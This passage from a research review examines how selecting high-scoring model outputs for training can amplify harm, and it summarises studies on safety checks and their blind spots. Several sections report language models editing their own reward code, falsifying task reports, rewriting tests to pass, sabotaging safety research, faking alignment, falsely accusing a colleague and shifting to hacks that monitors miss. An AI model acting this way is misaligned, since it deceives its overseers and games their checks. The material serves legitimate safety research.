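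The theorem assumes that the reward is fixed and bounded, that the starting model already gives top-scoring outputs with some probability, and that each new model learns the selected distribution exactly. It doesn't reliably predict what happens in a few rounds of training a chatbot. Nearly every long answer has a different score, so in the limit the model may give only one answer to each prompt, and the developer will stop training long before that point.

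Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with a model that generates small pictures in ten categories. In each round the model made 50,000 pictures, and a simulated chooser kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate within ten rounds. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever category it rated most likely. This reward was not designed to favour any category, but the classifier was more confident about some than others, and the categories' shares of the pictures became steadily more unequal. Harmful answers can become more common in a similar indirect way, under a score that does not reward harm.

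### Mixing in outside data

Developers can slow the process by adding data from outside the loop, such as human writing or answers from the original model. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward still ends up higher than in the outside data, but that the model stays within a fixed distance of those data if selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the mix. The same reasoning limits harm. If selected answers are a share *c* of the mix and the model starts out matching the outside data, the rate of a behaviour can never exceed its original rate multiplied by

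$$\frac{1-c}{1-cK}$$

If each selected answer is the best of 4 and selected answers make up 10% of the mix, the multiplier is 1.5, so a rate of 5% could never rise above 7.5%. With the best of 32, the guarantee holds only if selected answers make up less than about 3% of the mix, a share so small that it defeats much of the method's purpose.

Larger shares can still help, though without a guarantee. When a third of the pictures were selected and the rest were real, the ten categories stayed roughly equal and the reward rose before levelling off. But mixing may only lower the level at which the rate of harmful answers settles. If selection triples the odds of harm in every round, and half of the mix is outside data with no harmful answers, a rate of 5% still climbs to 25% before levelling off. The outside data would drive the rate to zero only if selected answers made up less than a third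 of the mix.

Outside data give less protection when people choose outputs maliciously. In similar experiments with images, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not counter the malicious choices.

Users' tastes may also change as they get used to a model's output. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, extend the theory by letting preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. Without outside data, any output with a large enough early lead can take over, because the model and its users reinforce each other. In their picture experiment, aeroplanes grew from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds when the simulated users initially liked aeroplanes, and cats took over when they started out liking cats. With 90% real pictures, the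 categories stayed close to equal in both cases.

Wei and colleagues prove that enough outside data leads to the same outcome from any starting point, but their condition is extremely conservative. Even for users with fairly mild preferences, selected outputs can make up only about 0.3% of the mix. In practice, the choice of outside data mattered more than the amount. The researchers wanted each of four categories to stay above 8% of the output. This failed when an even mix of real pictures made up half of the training data, but worked when a mix weighted towards those four categories made up only a third. By analogy, a developer worried about flattery might do better to add honest corrections than general text, though the experiment did not involve chatbots.

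### Expert iteration on tasks that reward cheating

Repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning is also called expert iteration. Denison and colleagues tested whether this kind of training on mild misbehaviour leads to worse misbehaviour in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained models on a sequence of tasks with exploitable scoring, starting with sycophancy. Some of the trained models later edited the code that calculated their own reward, although they had never been trained on that task.

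McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, repeated the sequence with GPT-4o-mini. In the first task, the model scored well by agreeing with a user's philosophical views, and in the second by overrating bad poems. In the next two, it scored well by reporting that a checklist for launching a training run was complete when some items were unfinished. After each task, the researchers fine-tuned the latest model on its successful attempts, then used it to produce attempts at the next task. They stopped a run if a task produced fewer than ten successes.

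They compared two ways of producing attempts. In one, the model tried each task once. In the other, it had up to five tries, and after each it saw its reward and wrote a reflection on how to improve. Both methods had the same budget of output tokens. The table gives the number of successful attempts used for training in each of three runs, with a dash where a run had stopped.

| Task | Single attempts | With retries |
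|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user's philosophy | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Overrating poems | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| False checklist report, first version | –, –, 19 | 12, 45, 5 |
| False checklist report, second version | –, –, 342 | 78, 144, – |

The last single-attempt figure shows how quickly a rare behaviour can become common. Before training, GPT-4o-mini never falsified the second checklist in 10,240 attempts. After training on the three earlier tasks, it did so 342 times within 100,000 output tokens, or about once every 290 tokens, even though the previous round had supplied only 19 examples.

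The final test asked how many training episodes the model had completed. No file contained the answer, but the model could edit its reward function. The untrained model never edited it in 10,240 attempts. Some tampering appeared in two of the three runs after training with retries, though McKee-Reid and colleagues describe it as very rare. No tampering appeared after training with single attempts.

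This difference is weak evidence that retries matter. If two of the six runs were going to produce tampering whichever method they used, both would fall in the same group by chance 40% of the time. Two of the single-attempt runs had stopped after the second task, so only one single-attempt run tested a model that had completed the sequence.

Retries had a clearer effect before any training. When allowed to retry and reflect, GPT-4o-mini falsified the second checklist in 2% of its sessions, and the most affected of three stronger models did so in 97%. Selecting high-scoring answers can only amplify behaviour that appears among the candidates, and retries add behaviour that single attempts almost never produce.

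The tasks were also designed so that only cheating could earn a high score. Every example in the training set therefore showed cheating, whereas in ordinary training most high-scoring answers would be honest. McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that Denison's team had obtained similar results when a preference model also contributed to the reward.

### A small share of cheating in the training data

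In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a more ordinary mixture of honest answers and cheats. They asked OpenAI's o4-mini to solve arithmetic puzzles by editing a program, and kept every attempt that passed the program's tests. The model could also pass by rewriting the tests or changing the puzzle, and it sometimes did this without being told to when it could not find a solution. Of the 15,599 attempts that passed, about 1.2% (fewer than 200) were cheats.

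The researchers fine-tuned other models on these attempts and then trained them by reinforcement learning, with the same tests as the main reward. Fine-tuning alone left the rate of cheating near zero. During reinforcement learning, cheating began to rise within 100 steps, and it eventually reached 96% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model had not learned to cheat when it was trained by reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the cheats before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero throughout and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. This comparison is good evidence that the few selected cheats caused the later cheating.

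Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, even after training to imitate the same data, and the cheating rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%. When the researchers trained three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, the share of cheats in the set affected how often the models cheated. Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 19% of the time when the share was 5%, and about half the time when it was 10% or 20%.

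The large increases came from reinforcement learning, but repeated imitation could also produce them if honest attempts often failed. A cheat always passes the tests, so if honest attempts pass a fifth of the time, keeping only the passing attempts multiplies the odds of cheating by five each round. Starting from 1.2%, the rate would be 5.7% after one round, 23% after two and 60% after three, if honest attempts did not improve. In the o4-mini data, however, the filter kept about 97% of all attempts, so it barely changed the share of cheats. If this reasoning is right, the danger is greatest on hard problems, where honest attempts fail most often.

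The cheating also spread to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, Khalifa and colleagues counted how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 3% in the original model to 38% after both stages. This model had overridden the tests on the puzzles, but on HumanEval it cheated by hard-coding the expected answers. This fits a suggestion by Wang and colleagues that models can learn a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator instead of doing the task. However, a language model identified the cheats on HumanEval, and its judgments agreed only moderately to substantially with those of humans.

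### Loss of safety during self-training

A model can also become less safe without any harmful answers in its training data. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, a reinforcement-learning method in which one model both sets and solves coding problems. After training, the models responded safely to harmful requests less often. The researchers also tested safety every ten steps over 200 steps of training and found that it declined gradually throughout.

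Selection probably did not cause this decline, since the problems were about code and the model earned no reward for complying with harmful requests. The model may simply have lost some of its earlier tendency to refuse. Shao and colleagues describe a similar loss in a computer-use agent as "catastrophic forgetting". The rise in harmful compliance that Africa and Mani found after consistency training may have the same explanation.

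Safety can fall even when the model's parameters stay the same. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent store strategies from three rounds of software tasks and consult them later. The share of harmful code requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In another experiment, closer to selection by score, the memory held past actions and the feedback they had received. In more than 60% of cases, leading models copied actions that had earned good feedback but harmed the user or the business, such as offering refunds that nobody had requested. The researchers wrote the 40 test cases and their histories by hand, so this figure does not measure how often the problem would arise in normal use.

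### From reward hacking to wider misalignment

Selecting for one fault may produce others that the score never rewarded. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave models information about how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained them by reinforcement learning in environments where those cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned.

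Attempts to reproduce this with open models have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the cheats, all four learned to use them under most settings. Misalignment appeared much less consistently. In one setting, the researchers instead taught the models about the cheats through synthetic documents. The two GPT-OSS models then did not learn to cheat, while the runs that did learn had overall misalignment rates of 5.7% to 12.8%.

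Most of that misalignment came from a single test, in which the model could expand its own role by falsely accusing a human colleague of breaking financial rules. It did so in 15% to 65% of cases, depending on the run. On general open questions, the same models gave misaligned answers only 2.1% to 3.5% of the time. The documents had also raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, so cheating was not the only cause. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B became significantly less misaligned than its baseline.

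Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect with Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the spread, which suggests that misalignment spreads partly because the model already associates cheating with wrongdoing. However, Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from such instructions.

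All three studies used reinforcement learning, which differs from rejection-sampling fine-tuning once nearly every answer cheats. In Jose and Stastny's runs, nearly every answer eventually passed by cheating. GRPO learns only from score differences within a group of answers, so the model then stops changing. In the runs where they kept tracking misalignment after that point, it levelled off. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning would keep training the model to imitate the passing answers, all of them cheats, even though selection would no longer change how common cheating was.

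Training a model to imitate mostly harmful examples can make it behave badly on other subjects too. Africa and Mani's models, for instance, did so after training on risky financial advice. A training set chosen by score may contain only a few harmful answers, which are less certain to have the same effect. Khalifa and colleagues leave open whether the small share of cheating examples in their data could lead to deliberate deception as well as more cheating.

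Even training on many examples of cheating does not always make a model cheat in new ways. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable flaw. The researchers fine-tuned models on some of the exploits and tested them on others. GPT-OSS models used the new exploits more often whether or not they were prompted to cheat, while Qwen models did so only when prompted.

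## Checking answers for safety before ranking them

In most of the experiments so far, models learned from answers chosen by score alone. Developers can add a separate safety check. Such checks make mistakes, and a harmful answer that passes is called a false acceptance. The check can come before the ranking, after it or as part of the score, and its position determines what happens to an answer that fails.

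| Position of the check | If one answer fails | If all N answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ranking | It drops out, and the best of the rest wins | The prompt adds nothing to the training set |
| On the winner only | The prompt drops out, unless the developer tries the runner-up | The prompt adds nothing to the training set |
| Inside the score | It loses points but stays in the ranking | The least bad answer wins and becomes a training example |

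### Before or after the ranking

If developers check answers for safety before ranking them, only answers that pass can enter the training set. *STAR-S* (2026), a paper on teaching models to reason about safety rules, describes a pipeline with such a filter. The developers use a moderation model to select the sampled answers that refuse a harmful request or comply with a harmless one, then fine-tune on those.

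A developer who ranks answers first can save computation by checking only the top one. If it fails, moving down the ranking until an answer passes gives the same result as checking every answer first, whereas dropping the prompt loses more training examples. In the worked example, where 5% of answers are harmful, suppose a check passes 10% of harmful answers and 95% of harmless ones. With the best of four, harmful answers make up about 1% of the training set under either method, but dropping prompts loses 13% of the prompts and checking first loses almost none. If some prompts attract more harmful answers than others, dropping also removes more of those prompts, and the model may need good examples there most.

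Developers can also rewrite an answer that fails the safety check instead of discarding it. *GR-SAP* (2026), a paper on keeping models safe during fine-tuning, reports that training on rewritten answers produced safer models than leaving the unsafe answers out. It argues that the failures come from difficult requests near the limit of what is safe, so the rewritten answers teach the model to refuse those requests.

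Dropping the prompt is safer when nearly every answer is harmful. Suppose all 32 answers to a prompt are harmful and each has an independent 10% chance of passing the check. Testing only the top-scoring answer, and dropping the prompt if it fails, puts a harmful answer in the training set 10% of the time. Keeping the best answer that passes raises this to 97%, because at least one of the 32 almost always passes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) analyses this problem for systems that propose actions until a check accepts one. With *k* tries, the risk can be up to *k* times that of one try, but it does not grow if the check makes the same mistake on every candidate.

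*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. The more answers a model had to generate before one passed an automatic test, the more likely the passing answer was to be wrong. Suppose a test accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If one answer in ten passes, 9% of the passing answers are wrong, but if only one in fifty passes, about half are. A developer could therefore discard prompts on which very few answers pass the safety check, even if one of those answers scores well.

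### Putting safety into the score

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for Llama 2, its 2023 family of chatbots, because the two goals can conflict. According to *Llama 2* (2023), its largest model first went through several versions using only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and the smaller models learned from the answers selected for it. In a later reinforcement-learning stage, Meta combined the two scores as follows:

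$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under this rule, an answer that fails the safety threshold is ranked by its safety score, however helpful it is. But the rule doesn't exclude that answer, so in best-of-N sampling a failing answer with a safety score of 0.10 would rank above a harmless but useless one with a helpfulness score of 0.05. The threshold also caught only 55% of the unsafe answers in Meta's safety test set, although 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

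OpenAI instead adds points for safety to the helpfulness score. In the method that Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe, a language model estimates how likely it is that each of about 20 statements about an answer is true, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". The total reward for an answer *c* to a prompt *p* is

$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{helpful}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

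where φ_i is mostly the estimated probability that statement *i* is true and *w_i* is its weight. The researchers fitted the weights on synthetic examples so that an ideal answer would outscore a clumsy one, and a clumsy refusal would outscore an answer with forbidden content. A sum always allows some trade-off, however, and a harmful answer that was much more helpful than any in those examples could still come out ahead.

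In reinforcement learning, the rules balanced safety and compliance with harmless requests better than human safety labels did. Human evaluators found that 97.3% of answers from the model trained with rules were free of forbidden content, compared with 93.6% for a model trained only for helpfulness and 100% for one trained on human safety data. But the model trained on human safety data complied with only 84.7% of harmless requests, compared with 97.0% for the model trained with rules. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says the company has used the method since launching GPT-4.

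For GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied the two scores instead. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give each answer a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and use the reward *r* = *h* × *s*. A severe violation has *s* = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful the answer is. An answer with a milder violation can still score higher than a perfectly safe one. For example, *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.6 give a reward of 0.54, while a perfectly safe answer with *h* = 0.5 gets 0.5. At an earlier stage, OpenAI also fine-tunes the model on its own answers to safety-related prompts, after a judge model removes the unsafe ones. In a controlled comparison, the resulting model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses than a model trained to refuse, and about as safe on openly malicious ones.

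A safety check can also affect the score indirectly if it is used to select a reward model's training examples. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes using a content-safety classifier to decide which answers its reward model should learn to prefer and which to reject. Wrongly accepting an unsafe answer at that stage could do more damage than accepting one into the chatbot's training set, because the reward model might learn to give similar answers high scores.

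### The worked example with a check

In the worked example, keeping every high scorer (60% of harmful answers and 20% of harmless ones) triples the odds of harm each round. Now add the check that passes 10% of harmful answers and 95% of harmless ones, whatever their score. A harmful answer enters the training set with probability 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, and a harmless one with probability 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19. The odds of harm therefore change by a factor of

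$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.10}{0.20 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.06}{0.19} \approx 0.32$$

The odds of harm now fall to about a third each round instead of tripling, and one round takes the rate of harm from 5% to 1.6%. The check doesn't have to be very accurate to reduce harm. It only has to pass fewer than 32% of harmful answers, which is a third of the rate at which it passes harmless ones. The Llama 2 threshold missed 45% of unsafe answers, so it would not have been good enough as a plain filter here. Even if it had passed every harmless answer, the odds of harm would have grown by 35% a round.

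Wrongly accepting harmful answers matters more than wrongly rejecting harmless ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows this for best-of-N sampling with a scorer that only outputs yes or no. Wrong acceptances limit the share of good answers among those selected, no matter how many samples are drawn, whereas drawing more samples can make up for wrong rejections. But wrong rejections still do damage when the check also makes wrong acceptances. If the check in the example passed only half of the harmless answers, the odds of harm would fall to 0.6 times their starting value, not 0.32.

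The result also depends on which harmful answers pass. If the 10% that pass are all high scorers, the factor rises from 0.32 to 0.53. This could easily happen, since polite, good writing may both raise a harmful answer's reward score and make a safety classifier less likely to flag it.

### Overt and subtle harm

Real checks catch some kinds of harm much more easily than others. Suppose that, of all answers, 4% are overtly harmful, such as instructions for a crime, and 1% are subtly harmful, such as bad advice that sounds reasonable, which keeps the total at 5%. Suppose also that the check passes 1% of the overtly harmful answers and 80% of the subtly harmful ones, and everything else stays the same. On average, it then passes 16.8% of harmful answers, well below the 32% limit. The last column of the table shows what a developer would predict from that average.

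| Rounds completed | Overt harm | Subtle harm | Total harm | Total predicted from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | under 0.01% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 1.5% |
| 3 | under 0.01% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 0.8% |
| 4 | under 0.01% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0.4% |

The prediction is right for one round and then badly wrong. Overt harm nearly disappears, but the odds of subtle harm grow by a factor of 0.60 × 0.80 / (0.20 × 0.95) = 2.5 every round. By the second round, subtle answers make up 95% of the remaining harm, so the unchanged check now passes 76% of harmful answers. A developer therefore needs to know the false-acceptance rate for each type of harm, because any type above the limit will grow, however low the average is. Measuring harm with the same check would hide the problem, because the check misses most of the remaining harm.

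The table assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that the check passes the same share of each type in every round. If the model copied the accepted answers exactly, everything it wrote in the next round would pass, as with a fixed reward model, and the check would remove nothing after the first round. If the score still depended partly on luck, as it does with user approval, total harm would then go from 2.7% to 7.7%, 20.1% and 43.0%. Even with the check that passes 10% of every kind of harm, total harm would fall to 1.6% after one round and then climb to 4.7%, 13.0% and 31.0%. Real training probably falls between the table's assumption and exact copying.

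### Which kinds of harm checks miss

Experiments with reinforcement learning have produced a similar shift towards harm that a check can't detect. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies tasks in which a weak monitor can detect some forms of reward hacking but never others. When the researchers penalised the forms that the monitor detected, the models ended up using the undetectable forms at a high rate. A penalty pushes a model away from detected behaviour more directly than a filter does, so the experiment does not show how fast the shift would happen in rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

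Safety classifiers tend to miss harm that nobody states openly. *GLiGuard* (2026) lists requests that its classifier wrongly labeled safe. Some hid the harm in a long, sophisticated story, some expressed it indirectly, and others asked for persuasive misinformation as if it were an ordinary writing task. The classifier also missed short remarks that were unsafe only in the context of a longer conversation, which it did not have. These errors were on users' requests, but answers can be indirect in the same ways.

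A stricter check is not a complete solution, because it can also reject harmless answers. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of conversations with AI companions. Categories that depend on implied intent, such as manipulation, were the hardest to judge. Many models flagged conversations wrongly, and the share of safe conversations labelled harmful ranged from 3% to 90% across models. A judge that rejected 90% of harmless answers would leave little to train on. If it rejected a smaller share of the harmful answers, the remaining training data would contain a higher proportion of harmful answers than before the check.

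A reward model and a safety check can also have the same blind spot, particularly if they learned from similar data. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) deliberately left some categories of harm, including environmental damage, out of a reward model's training. The model then gave 3.91 to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals and 3.48 to a safe answer about violence, a category it had been trained on, although scores on different prompts are only roughly comparable. If a safety check had the same gap in its training, the advice could pass the check and then rank highest.

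Liu and colleagues propose sending people the answers on which the model and the reward model disagree most. For each answer *y* to a prompt *x*, they calculate

$$\left|\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\log \pi(y \mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|$$

where *r* is the proxy reward and π is the probability that the model gives the answer. The means μ and standard deviations σ come from a sample of answers to the same prompt. A high value often means that the model rarely gives the answer but the reward model likes it. This suits selection by score well, since rare answers with high scores are the ones that best-of-N sampling can multiply most. But the method relies on the starting model having mostly good habits. If a model already flatters users in most of its answers and the reward model likes flattery, the two agree, and nobody gets asked to look.

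### Selection among the accepted answers

Even when a safety check makes few errors, the ranking that follows can favour the harmful answers it let through. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses a system that draws N answers, removes those that fail a learned safety check, and returns the highest scorer among the rest. If none pass, it returns nothing. The accepted set contains harmless answers and false acceptances, which are harmful answers that passed the check. The researchers call it safety hacking when the system returns a false acceptance.

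Whether this happens depends on how many high-scoring answers of each kind the accepted set contains. For any score *t*, let *a(t)* be the probability that a single sampled answer is harmless, passes the check and scores above *t*. Let *b(t)* be the same probability for a harmful answer. Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a harmful answer is at least

$$\big(1-a(t)\big)^N - \big(1-a(t)-b(t)\big)^N$$

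and at most

$$1-\big(1-b(s)\big)^N + \big(1-a(s)-b(s)\big)^N$$

for any scores *t* and *s*. The lower bound is the probability that at least one accepted harmful answer scores above *t* while no accepted harmless one does, in which case a harmful answer must win. The upper bound comes from the opposite situation. If an accepted harmless answer scores above *s* and no accepted harmful one does, a harmful answer cannot win.

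Suppose 1% of all sampled answers are harmful, pass the check and score higher than any harmless answer can. Then *a(t)* is zero at the top harmless score, and the lower bound becomes 1 − 0.99^N. This is 4% for N = 4, 28% for N = 32, 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500.

The chance that the top-scoring accepted answer is harmful approaches 100% if the cutoff can rise with N so that N × *a(t)*, the expected number of accepted harmless answers above it, shrinks towards zero while N × *b(t)*, the expected number of accepted harmful ones, grows without limit. This is what it means for the false acceptances to have the heavier upper tail, and it doesn't require harmful answers to outscore every possible harmless one. If errors in the reward model follow bell curves, for instance, a wider curve for the harmful answers is enough, however rare they are and even if their average score is lower.

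A check can be accurate on average and still fail to prevent this. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible answers, one harmless and one harmful. The harmful answer has probability ε, but it passes the check and scores higher. As ε shrinks, the average errors of both the check and the reward model approach zero, yet the chance of returning the harmful answer from N samples is still 1 − (1 − ε)^N. With ε at 0.1%, that chance is 3.2% for 32 samples and about 95% for 3,000, so a low error rate does help when N is small.

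### A simulation with a rare kind of error

Wachi and colleagues illustrated the theory with a simulation in which 39% of the answers are harmless and pass the check, 1% are harmful but pass, and the check correctly rejects the other 60%. The harmless answers have a true quality of 0.8, and the harmful ones that pass have a true quality of 0.2. The reward model adds random errors to these values, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the harmless answers and 1.0 for the harmful ones. Most of the harmful answers that pass therefore score poorly, but a few score extremely well.

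The share of returned answers that were harmful rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192, while average true quality fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random from the accepted answers kept the harmful share near 2.3% for every number of samples. When the researchers gave harmful and harmless answers the same spread of errors, the harmful share fell to zero by 32 samples, because the harmless answers then nearly always had the top scores.

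Training pipelines usually draw far fewer than 8,192 answers to a prompt. With 32 answers and the same settings, the rate would be about 6%. Several rounds of training could still bring it close to the rate for 8,192 answers, because the effect of selection compounds.

### Two reward models with opposite effects

The effect was much smaller with real language models, and its direction depended on the reward model. Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from three collections used to test whether models comply with harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each prompt. Llama Guard 3, a public safety classifier, checked the answers, and a second classifier from the HarmBench benchmark judged which accepted answers were actually harmful. The researchers then ranked the same accepted answers with two reward models.

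| Reward model | Harmful, N = 1 | Harmful, N = 256 | No harmless answer passed, N = 256 | A harmful answer outscored the harmless ones, N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The last two columns split the harmful winners at N = 256 by cause, and the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding. Both reward models ranked the same answers after the same check, so the gap between 13.4% and 6.8% comes entirely from the ranking. Among the accepted answers, Beaver was more likely to give very high scores to harmful ones than to harmless ones, and Skywork did the reverse.

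Comparing N = 1 with N = 256 is harder because the rates leave out cases in which no answer passed. Drawing more answers brings in prompts on which answers rarely pass, and these may be riskier than the rest. Choosing at random among the accepted answers gives a baseline that includes the same prompts, and the rate of harm with Beaver rose further above that baseline as N grew. The researchers repeated the experiment with ShieldGemma, another classifier, as the check. With Beaver as the reward model, the rate rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, but standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points leave the size of that rise uncertain.

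Nobody checked the verdicts by hand in these experiments. A "false acceptance" here is an answer that Llama Guard passed but the HarmBench classifier flagged. That classifier may have been wrong in some cases, and Wachi and colleagues say they do not treat it as ground truth.

The results also don't show that Skywork's reward models are safe in general. The prompts were requests for harmful content, and in Fein and colleagues' tests a Skywork model sometimes favoured answers that agreed with users who were wrong.

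### Limits on how strongly to select

Developers can reduce the risk by selecting less strongly. Let κ be the share of harmful answers in the accepted set, and let *w* be how much more often the system returns a given accepted answer than a random choice from that set would. The average of *w* is 1. Wachi and colleagues use the average of *w*², which they call *C*, to measure how far selection departs from a random choice. They prove that

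$$\left|P(\text{harmful}) - \kappa\right| \le \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

By the covariance identity, the change in the rate of harm equals the covariance between harm and *w*. That covariance is at most the product of their standard deviations, which are √(κ(1 − κ)) for harm and √(C − 1) for *w*.

If 2.5% of the accepted answers are harmful and *C* is 1.1, selection can raise the rate to at most 7.4%. If *C* is 1, every accepted answer is equally likely to be selected, and the rate stays at 2.5%. In ordinary best-of-N sampling, *C* grows roughly in proportion to N, the number of accepted candidates, so the bound stops being useful when N is large. Selection can also multiply any answer's probability by at most N, which gives a tighter bound when N is small.

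The researchers propose a method called constrained pessimistic sampling to keep *C* small for every N. It caps extreme scores, gives higher-scoring answers more weight, and picks an answer at random according to those weights. Raising a setting, β, spreads the weights more evenly, and *C* is at most 1 plus the range of the capped scores divided by β. In the simulation, β = 1 kept the rate of harm between 1.5% and 2.4% for every N up to 8,192. With β = 0.02, which is close to always taking the top scorer, the rate reached 15.2% at N = 8,192.

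No such limit can remove harmful answers that have already passed the check. The method uses only the scores of the accepted answers, so it treats a harmful answer with a good score the same as a harmless one. It also limits selection when selection would have helped. With Skywork as the reward model and N = 256, the method returned harmful answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the top-scoring answer.

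A simpler limit is to choose at random from a top fraction of the answers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes Jessica Taylor's work on this idea, which Taylor calls quantilization. Picking at random from the top 10% makes no answer more than ten times as likely as before, so expected harm can rise at most tenfold. If 0.5% of the accepted answers are harmful, at most 5% of the selected ones can be. The strength of the guarantee depends on the distribution it starts from, and it covers only one round.

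Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea in training. Carey ranked human demonstrations of three simple computer tasks using a flawed score, then trained models to imitate only the highest-scoring ones. This is close to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, except that people supplied the examples. In all three tasks, these models did better by the true measure than reinforcement learning agents, which were trained to maximise the flawed score and learned to exploit it. Compared with models that imitated all the demonstrations, they did clearly better in one task but somewhat worse in the other two.

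### From answering users to training

Wachi and colleagues selected answers to return to users and did not train any model on them, so it is an inference that the same errors would affect training. The selection step is identical. If 13.4% of the highest-scoring answers to some set of prompts are harmful, then 13.4% of the training examples for those prompts are harmful too. A model trained on them may learn only some of the harmful behavior.

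The effects may be weaker in training because most training prompts are ordinary requests, not attempts to obtain harmful content, and developers usually draw far fewer than 256 answers. But they may be stronger because a system that selects answers for users checks every answer for safety, whereas a trained model may answer users without a check. Training over several rounds also falls outside the theory, which covers only independent candidates from a fixed model. Wachi and colleagues suggest that procedures which repeatedly steer a model towards high scores may amplify a safety check's errors more, but they did not test this.

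Developers could look for the problem before training by measuring η, the rate of harm at each score, only among answers that pass the check. Most of the effort should go into labelling the highest-scoring answers by hand, because the model will imitate those. A separate curve for each type of harm would be more informative than a single curve, since the total can hide a small but rising rate of subtle harm. If a type of harm is rare, though, even a large sample may contain too few accepted examples of it to show whether its curve rises.

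## Using a language model to veto harmful training examples

A second language model can check training data for safety by reading each candidate example and removing the harmful ones. In an early test, described in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win the approval of simulated users and had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations from the training data. The vetoes often reduced harm but did not reliably prevent it, and in one setting the chatbot replaced open lying with something subtler.

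### Four settings

The researchers chose four uses of a chatbot in which they expected a harmful answer to please the user.

| Setting | What the user brings | What wins approval | Starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A temptation or bad habit, such as drugs, gambling or violence | Encouraging it | 76,800 |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, which fails with an error the user can't see | Hiding the error | 12,800 |
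| Action advice | Doubts about doing something risky, such as skipping medication | Encouraging it, because users who go ahead enjoy it and rate later answers higher | 25,600 |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's leanings | Agreeing, however extreme the view | 12,800 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the starting points. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Another copy of Llama played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10, except in action advice, where GPT-4o-mini did this because Llama was not realistic enough. The researchers built the flaw in the feedback into the instructions for these simulated users. In the booking setting, for example, they wrote that the user "doesn't like errors".

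In each round, the chatbot held a new set of conversations. The researchers labeled the highest-rated 1/16 of them as approved and the lowest-rated 1/16 as disapproved, to simulate thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. They then trained the model with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and used the updated model for the next round. They continued until the ratings stopped rising.

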